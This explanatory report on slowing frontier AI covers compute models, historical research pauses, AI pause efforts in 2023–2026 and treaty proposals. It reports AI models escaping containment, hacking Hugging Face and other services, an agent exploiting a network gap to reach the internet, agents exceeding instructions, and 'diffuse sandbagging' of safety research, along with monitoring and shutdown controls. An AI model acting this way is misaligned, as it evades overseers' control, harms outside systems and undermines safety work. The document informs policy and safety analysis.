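Faster capability research makes the final system more dangerous if safety research does not speed up too. In Gan's scenario, 18 months of the usual safety research lowers the danger of the final model by almost 80%. If the company reached the same model in nine months while safety research continued at the same monthly rate, researchers would have half as much safety knowledge and the model would be about 2.2 times as dangerous. On these assumptions, slowing capability research to half that speed would restore the lost nine months and reduce the danger, even if researchers became no more productive.

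AI could also make safety researchers more productive. It can write their code, run experiments and search for faults in other models, and it already does similar tasks in capability research. If AI doubled the speed of both safety and capability research, the final model in the example would be no more dangerous than before, and a delay would be less urgent. METR's estimate does not show whether this is happening, because it concerns progress in capabilities, mostly on tasks with clear answers. Checking whether a model would remain honest if it had the chance to take power is much harder than checking whether a program runs faster.

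AI help also creates a risk. Anthropic's report considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a misaligned model could weaken safety research by deliberately doing slightly worse work across many tasks, without any single obvious failure. Anthropic thought its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from this, at least for the kinds of misalignment it considered most plausible. But if METR's doubts about the company's methods are justified, developers should not assume that twice as much AI-assisted safety research provides twice as much protection.

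The value of delay would be much clearer if researchers knew how much a given amount of safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe, and how much of what they learn still applies to stronger models. Nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe directly, but developers could test how well safety methods carry over by designing a safeguard using one model, applying it unchanged to the next, and recording how often it fails.

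Such evidence would help even if it left a wide range of possibilities. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who can rule out only productivity below 69% of the assumed rate has to impose the plan that sacrifices 13% of five-year services. Ruling out anything below the full assumed rate would reduce that loss to 4.1%. If productivity might be below 57%, no plan can guarantee both the cap on danger and the one-year limit on delay, so the regulator would have to accept more risk or a longer wait.

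## Earlier technologies that were held back

Nobody has measured how much a pause in AI would improve safety, but scientists and governments have held back other technologies, in some cases long enough ago to judge the results. These cases provide some evidence about whether people can stop work that rivals might continue, and whether they use the time well.

### Technologies that nobody built

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas lists technologies that were long delayed and projects that governments abandoned. They are counterexamples to an assumption often made by people who think a slowdown is hopeless, that somebody will always build a technology if it is possible and useful. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller planned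 a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. Countries started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

Maas finds that some governments stopped work on a technology because they thought it would not work or would cost too much, and others because of political instability or quarrels between institutions. Treaty commitments, public pressure, and concern about risk or reputation seemed to motivate only a few of these decisions. Cancelling a project such as a hovertrain therefore does not show that a government would give up a technology it badly wanted.

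The nuclear example is also less encouraging than it looks. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and humanity has survived so far. But if one misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, persuading most countries not to build it would not be enough.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She describes the list as guesswork and does not estimate how much faster each technology would have advanced. Nobody knows, for instance, whether the trials would have produced a working vaccine.

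She also argues that economic pressure is weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This example shows how long people can overlook a valuable technology, but it is weaker evidence about AI because the companies building AI already know what it might be worth.

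Neither list can provide a success rate. Technologies that nobody built leave few records, so Maas thinks his list understates how often people hold back. When a government gives up a promising technology, later observers also tend to assume that it would never have worked. But the lists can also overstate restraint, because Maas and Grace were looking for it and did not count the technologies that people built despite serious warnings. Secret programmes also leave few records. Someone compiling such a list in 1985 might well have included the Soviet Union, which had renounced biological weapons but was secretly still developing them.

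### The pause on gene splicing

Recombinant DNA technology joins genes from different organisms. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause uncontrolled growth in hamster cells, and a colleague warned him that it might cause cancer in people. Berg dismissed the warning at first but abandoned the experiment a few months later (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). Other scientists soon made gene splicing much easier, and in July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause.

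Berg's group asked scientists to pause only two kinds of experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). One gave bacteria types of drug resistance they did not already have, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. The group asked only for caution with other animal DNA. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume the research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976.

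The guidelines set four levels of physical protection, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on the way out. Biologists could also make the organism itself safer, and for some experiments the guidelines required them to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory.

The pause gave scientists time to agree on rules, but they learned little about the danger during it. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg concedes that the conference had few data to base a decision on. The evidence came later, from experiments done under the new rules, and by late 1978 the NIH had begun to relax those rules. Scientists went on to perform hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. This fits Barnett's view that people make technology safer by using it, though here they began with strict precautions.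 Because the danger turned out to be small, we can't tell from Asilomar whether seven months would have been enough to deal with a serious one.

Commercial interest appeared before the pause ended. In November 1974 Stanford University applied for a patent on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 and joined a race to produce human insulin in bacteria. In early 1977 a researcher in a competing laboratory used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the team kept working with the results after discovering the breach but eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

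Genentech found a legal way around the rules, which restricted work with natural animal genes. The company built an artificial insulin gene instead and had bacteria producing insulin by 1978. The rules had led it to a method that regulators considered less hazardous. A limit on the compute used to train AI could similarly lead developers to methods that need less compute, but those methods might be no safer.

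Congress never passed a law on gene splicing. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) says that the NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for the vast majority of the research, and that private companies followed them voluntarily. Nobody has that kind of financial control over frontier AI, which may help explain why the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause did not produce one. Paul Berg, who helped organize the 1975 Asilomar conference on gene splicing, doubted that its model would work for disputes involving economic self-interest or deep ethical conflict.

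### The American pause on virus research

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, usually to learn how it might become more dangerous in nature. After two groups made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, researchers halted work on that virus for a year (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*). In October 2014, the US government, alarmed by accidents at federal laboratories, began a wider pause. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air (NIH, *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*).

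U.S. officials expected to finish their review of gain-of-function research in 2015, according to BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014). The NIH did not lift the funding pause until December 2017, in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). During the 38-month pause, advisers weighed the risks and benefits of the research, and the government wrote a framework for reviewing dangerous proposals individually.

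The pause affected few projects. The Department of Health and Human Services reported that the NIH had initially identified 18 projects that might fall under it, and the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* called its extent and impact unclear. The director of the NIH said the agency had continued to fund some gain-of-function experiments throughout, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Laboratories with foreign or private money did not depend on the decision.

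After the long review, prominent critics still doubted that the benefits of gain-of-function research outweighed the risks. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* adds that some experts thought the framework left important questions open, such as how to publish results responsibly. A pause in AI development could also lead to a review panel but no agreement about the danger.

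### Gene-edited children and mirror life

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, so the person who develops from it can pass the change on. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create children until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. They had no power to enforce this. Less than three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who had worked largely in secret, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of protecting them from HIV. A third child was born later from another embryo he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

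Scientists around the world condemned him, and his breach did not start a race. Grace observes that countries barely pursue the technology, even without an explicit agreement, although she thinks it would make them more competitive. Similar moral views and fears seem to have been enough to hold them back.

Patients have also had alternatives to embryo editing. Researchers kept improving ways to edit a patient's own cells without affecting later generations. Since 2023 doctors have been able to treat sickle-cell disease by removing blood stem cells, editing them in a laboratory and returning them to the patient. Many couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead. Most families therefore lose little by waiting, which makes the rule easier to keep. The rule also remains useful if someone occasionally breaks it, because He's experiment endangered three children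 and any descendants they may have, whereas a single violation of a ban on superintelligence could endanger everyone.

Mirror life is closer to superintelligence in this respect. The molecules of every known organism have a particular handedness, as gloves do, and a mirror bacterium would be made of their mirror images. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and its natural enemies might be unable to attack it, so it could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. They asked that nobody create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt. Some of them had previously worked towards creating mirror life.

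They made this request at least a decade before they thought anyone could make mirror bacteria, which leaves much more time than Berg had. They also asked for a small sacrifice, because no company sells mirror bacteria and chemists can still make mirror-image molecules for drugs. It is too early to call this case a success, because nobody has yet had to give up making mirror bacteria when they were able to.

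### The ban on biological weapons

Berg and his colleagues kept biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar. In his opening remarks, the biologist David Baltimore called gene splicing possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already started a programme to use gene splicing for biological warfare.

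The United States unilaterally renounced biological weapons in November 1969, giving up a working arsenal. American plants could make 650 tons of biological agents a month, according to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999). Britain proposed a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries signed in 1972 and which took effect in 1975. The British draft banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014).

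At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, which could together produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Much of it operated under the cover of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian biotechnology organisation. Only about 15% of Biopreparat's work was civilian, and Davis thinks it employed at least 50,000 people at its height.

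Western governments had little good intelligence about any of this until the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in October 1989, almost eighteen years after the expansion began. American and British officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it, but talks on inspecting the military laboratories collapsed. Leitenberg reported that three of them were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Experts disagree about what the programme built. Davis wrote that missiles with plague warheads were ready before 1985, but Leitenberg found no evidence of them.

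Davis says that Soviet leaders did not believe the United States had really ended its biological weapons programme. American agencies had used a double agent to spread false reports that a secret programme continued. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the reports did not affect the leaders' decision about their own programme, though the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says that the reports may have reinforced what the leaders already believed. A country that paused AI alone would face the same difficulty, because the pause could reassure a rival only if the rival could verify it.

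In 2025 the US State Department assessed that North Korea had a national programme to develop offensive biological weapons, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that the same assessment raised concerns about Russia, Iran and China.

The treaty still has a better record than this cheating suggests. It has 188 members, and Imperiale and Casadevall point out that no state is documented to have attacked another with a biological weapon in the fifty years since the treaty took effect. They credit the treaty with keeping people safe, although fear of nuclear retaliation may also have helped. But a biological weapon does most of its harm only if someone uses it or lets it escape, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might do harm as soon as it was built. A treaty on superintelligence would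 therefore probably be worthless if a member could secretly break it for more than a decade.

### How AI compares

The table compares the five cases with frontier AI on the features most likely to affect whether restraint lasts. The entries are rough judgments.

| Technology | Commercial value | Visibility of the work | Who can do it | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Large within a few years | High, because scientists published | Many university laboratories, then companies | Potentially large |
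| Gain-of-function research | Small | High where public funders paid | A few specialised laboratories | Possible |
| Heritable gene editing | Modest | Low | Many laboratories and clinics | Little |
| Biological weapons | None | Very low | Governments | Large but unreliable |
| Mirror life | Little so far | High so far | Nobody yet | Possible |
| Frontier AI | Enormous | High for data centres, low for unreleased models | A few companies with vast compute | Large |

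The small number of frontier developers is the best reason for optimism about slowing AI. He Jiankui needed only a laboratory and a few willing couples to edit human embryos, whereas frontier AI needs huge data centres. But the Soviet bioweapons programme shows the limits of monitoring buildings, because Biopreparat's factories were visible but their purpose was secret. Inspectors of a data centre would likewise have to find out what its chips were computing.

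Self-interest could also help more than it did with biological weapons. Soviet leaders expected to aim their weapons at other people, but a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten its own makers. Grace argues that if AI is that dangerous, spreading good information might be enough to make people avoid it. Berg abandoned his experiment after little more than a telephone call and some conversations with friends. But a warning only deters people who accept it, and a government that thought it could control a superintelligence would still be tempted to build one in secret.

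Commercial value is the strongest reason for pessimism about slowing AI. Maas finds that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and offered no profitable products along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. He judges that AI has these features weakly or not at all. Each improved model can earn money long before anyone reaches superintelligence, so a pause would interrupt a business that already brings in money. Among earlier technologies, recombinant DNA came closest to this commercial pressure, and scientists racing to make insulin were breaking the rules less than three years after Berg's letter.

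A technology is also harder to restrict once people depend on it. Governments restricted genetically modified crops when few farmers grew them, but they have struggled to reduce the use of fossil fuels, which whole economies depend on. This is a reason to restrict frontier AI early, or to limit only new models and leave existing ones in use.

Military value, like profit, makes superintelligence harder to hold back than earlier technologies. The United States could give up biological weapons at little risk because it kept its nuclear ones. No existing weapon would make up for a rival's superintelligence in the same way.

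None of the five cases combined enormous expected profit, rapid progress and the fear of a single irreversible catastrophe. Recombinant DNA progressed rapidly and soon attracted investors, but its dangers proved slight. Mirror life might cause an irreversible catastrophe, but it is years away and nobody is making money from it. We therefore cannot use history to estimate how likely a pause in AI would be to hold. There is also no close precedent for a pause as long as some that have been proposed. Berg's moratorium lasted seven months and the gain-of-function pause just over three years, while the restraints that have lasted longer concern things most people could do without.

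## Attempts to slow AI from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and AI workers have repeatedly asked AI companies to slow down. By early December 2026, companies had stopped frontier work only briefly and on their own initiative, and no two had announced a joint pause.

| Date | Attempt | Delay sought | Frontier work that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter | At least six months | None announced |
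| October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Until superintelligence is safe and has public support | None announced |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI workers | None yet, only the means to slow down later | None announced |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI's first pause | Until OpenAI had better safeguards | Two weeks of some training |
| September 2026 | Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Perhaps a year or two | None so far |
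| September 2026 | OpenAI's second pause | Until OpenAI had fixed and tested its network controls | Up to 11 days of training and testing on its strongest models |

### Two public appeals and a company's promise

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. They wanted developers and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

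No laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he complained that the letter missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it reported that Gemini beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. For most of that time, no model on the market was clearly stronger than GPT-4, so anyone judging by product releases could have thought the industry had paused.

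In response to growing concern about AI, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Neither step limited training, and President Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025.

In October 2025 the same institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who included Hinton and Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. These conditions avoid a weakness of the 2023 letter, which would have let training resume after six months even if nobody had learned anything. But the 2023 letter set a clearer limit, because a company can tell whether it is training a model more powerful than GPT-4, while developers can disagree for years about whether a training run is a step towards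 superintelligence.

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing the development of stronger models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, a firm's credible commitment to go slowly also slows its competitors. Anthropic's experience cannot settle the disagreement, because the company never announced a halt under the policy.

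### A letter from inside the companies

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, was unusual because its signatories worked at the companies that would have to slow down, and Nolan notes that they included senior executives. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that they wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and rules a slowdown would require. By early August it had 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

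In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz supported the letter and thought its careful wording had attracted signatures. The drafters asked for preparation instead of immediate action, wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause or shutdown, and did not spell out the full danger. The number of signatures therefore shows that many AI workers want the option of slowing down, but not how many would use it now.

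Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI leaders increasingly agreed a slowdown might soon be necessary, but believed no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI had already begun to slow down on its own by then.

### OpenAI's first pause

In early July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI writes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they had also hacked four other services, which it did not name.

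OpenAI first responded by stopping research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, safer way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It halted internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

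OpenAI disclosed the longer pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had stopped reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The two weeks had already ended, and OpenAI gave no exact dates. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller runs and tests continued.

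OpenAI spent the time mainly on security and monitoring. Engineers separated risky work from the internet and from other internal systems, and removed shared services that a model might exploit. Automated monitoring had covered only the research that OpenAI considered most dangerous, but the company now required it for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. If the monitors detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

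OpenAI also began applying its existing alignment techniques at more stages of training, and it moved safety and alignment experiments to the new secure systems first. This resembles the plan in Gan's model, where a pause helps most if the company shifts resources from capability research to safety. But most of the measures OpenAI described would contain a misaligned model or detect its misbehavior, without making the model better aligned.

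OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the compute needed to run it. If a company's compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, needing 20% more compute for all its work would set the company back by about seven weeks. The actual setback is smaller because monitoring covers only some of OpenAI's compute, but a permanent safeguard could still slow development as much as a short pause.

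The pause did not delay Astra for long. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level and described the safeguards it would need for release. Astra had launched by September 11, when Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of the model had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The launch therefore came at most five weeks after the August 7 warning. OpenAI has not said when it would otherwise have released the model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of that time was a delay.

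### The second pause

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached the public internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. It should have been able to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network controls. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company wrote, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

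The new monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff stopped the run after two and a half hours. In July, OpenAI did not start treating the Hugging Face breach as a security incident until the day after one of the internal services involved had failed. The first pause seems to have improved detection, but a model still got out about a month after the company announced its stronger safeguards.

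OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of those models with tools. It announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing cases in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised not to resume until it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to pause again as AI developed.

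OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It had stopped the affected run first and widened the pause later, so the general halt may have lasted only about six days. ChatGPT and the company's service for software developers kept running throughout, as the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

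OpenAI did not resume the affected run. The run's rewards had already penalised this kind of escape, but the agent had escaped anyway, so OpenAI planned a new run with more alignment measures. This is a small piece of evidence that a pause has to address the model's tendency to look for gaps, because closing the gap in the network alone would leave that tendency unchanged.

Together, the two pauses lasted at most 25 days. If chips kept accumulating as they do in Gan's scenario, a complete 25-day halt at the start would delay the final model by only about nine days. OpenAI's pauses were only partial, though its security work also caused other delays. The main benefit of the pauses was probably the safeguards that remained afterwards.

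### What OpenAI changed

During the second pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for restarting. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that surprises at each new level of capability can make such arguments hard to construct.

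OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack its own containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reported that the models had found further ways around it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, described the whole revised system. Each model now passes through three stages (research, use by staff, and public release) and must pass a safety review before moving to the next.

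In the research stage, models train without internet access, and monitors watch everything a frontier model does. OpenAI writes that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage, because the models have not finished safety training. Research projects can also be much larger than anything customers run. In one, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which is famous in mathematics.

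A central control system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, whether or not researchers have built a stopping mechanism into their own programs. This is much faster than the two and a half hours in September, but the comparison is not quite fair because the 35 seconds exclude the time staff need to recognise the danger and decide to act. The models also stop if the control system itself fails.

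Once OpenAI's staff start using a model, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. The company tests the model's alignment beforehand and keeps monitoring it, but isolation is no longer the main protection. OpenAI now monitors frontier models in most of their internal and external uses, including every internal use with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). If the evidence of safety falls short at any stage, OpenAI may stop training or withhold release, but its own staff and board make that decision.

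### Amodei's three steps

Amodei said in September that he wanted slower progress because AI was speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how misaligned agents could behave. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, since other companies, including Anthropic, had experienced similar but less severe incidents.

His plan has three steps:

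1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
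3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which makes later promises easier to check but does not slow development. Bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees serve a similar purpose. Companies would go slower in the other two steps, but Amodei set no date or speed limit for them, and no level of capability that would trigger them. He wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

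OpenAI has since taken a similar first step. On November 16, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This is the clearest case so far of two rivals adopting the same measure, and it could help them verify a joint pause if they ever agreed on one.

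Evidence that OpenAI's rivals slowed down is weaker. After finding that its models had reached real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. Anthropic took these measures in response to its own incidents rather than to match OpenAI's pause. The newspaper did not report how long the measures lasted or how much frontier work they affected.

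### Antitrust law

Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui noted that the companies might struggle to agree. A week after that report, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

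Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then pay more or get less. Similar public statements alone do not prove an agreement, but a joint pause with fixed dates would be much easier to challenge, even if its purpose were safety. The lawsuit therefore threatens Amodei's second step more than it threatens pauses by a single company. It may also discourage executives from having the conversations they would need to arrange anything more.

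Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would allow companies to discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for one. OpenAI's own pauses give Altman's point some support, but a company acting alone cannot set limits for its rivals. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most antitrust experts who answered its question on the issue opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance would help only if it specified which kinds of agreement companies could safely make.

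### Competition with China

President Trump refused to slow American AI while OpenAI's second pause was under way. He said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there. Condon reports that Trump had just agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but thought fears about AI were overblown. Sharing information could make a later agreement easier to reach, but it does not commit either country to any delay.

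If the American lead is as large as Trump says, the United States could pause briefly without losing it. In Gan's example, a leader six months ahead can stop for about a year if its rival depends heavily on copying. An 11-day pause by one American company would use up very little of that time. The fear of losing to China is a stronger objection to the longer slowdowns that Amodei and others propose, especially if American companies cannot tell how close their rivals are.

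Amodei shares some of Trump's concern. That summer he warned that authoritarian governments could build more powerful AI than the United States, and he called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Willison describes this as part of Anthropic's response to a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download. A crackdown would also make an American pause safer by limiting copying.

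### Calling for a slowdown while racing

On November 18, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited promises the company had dropped in February. The Next Web reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, and included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026).

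The charge has some merit. METR estimated that in October, a month after Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before the recent acceleration. Amodei had also promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice companies' commercial advantage or the American lead, which makes such pacing easy for a leading company to support.

Anthropic defends itself by arguing that leaving the frontier would not stop others from advancing it. Before the statement was published, Amodei wrote that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that a careful company could push its competitors to be careful too. This position is consistent if rivals would otherwise race ahead, but a company that never intended to slow down could say the same, so outsiders have to look for actions that require Anthropic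 to give something up. Anthropic has given evaluators access and reportedly paused some training, but it has not announced a halt to its most advanced work.

OpenAI has done that twice and has also argued for shared rules. It says it will promote international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. In a newer proposal, it calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going past each limit. The limits could rise as people gained confidence in safety and became more capable themselves. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its own pause as a reason for rivals to adopt the same rules, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), published on December 1.

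The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to help judge when a model has reached a limit. Companies would have to measure perplexity on the same text for their scores to be comparable. OpenAI has not yet said where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to do to pass the check.

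## Plans for delays of years or decades and how they could fail

OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, and the company could order them on its own. A delay of years would require rules that bind rival companies and governments, and a way to catch violators. MIRI has drafted a treaty for a halt that could last decades. The AI Futures Project has a plan for slower development that would reach superintelligence in 2040.

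### A treaty against dangerous training

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that starts with the United States and China, which lead AI development and could press other countries to join. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

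The treaty limits the total number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so developers could not train a new model with even that much computation, though people could keep using existing models.

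Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, or the equivalent in other chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would stay with the chips to check whether they were running old models or training new ones, until engineers had built tamper-resistant monitors into the chips.

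These limits work together at first. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to exceed the treaty's upper limit. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. After five years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take only 4 × 10²¹, and the same 16 chips could train it in three days without anyone's approval.

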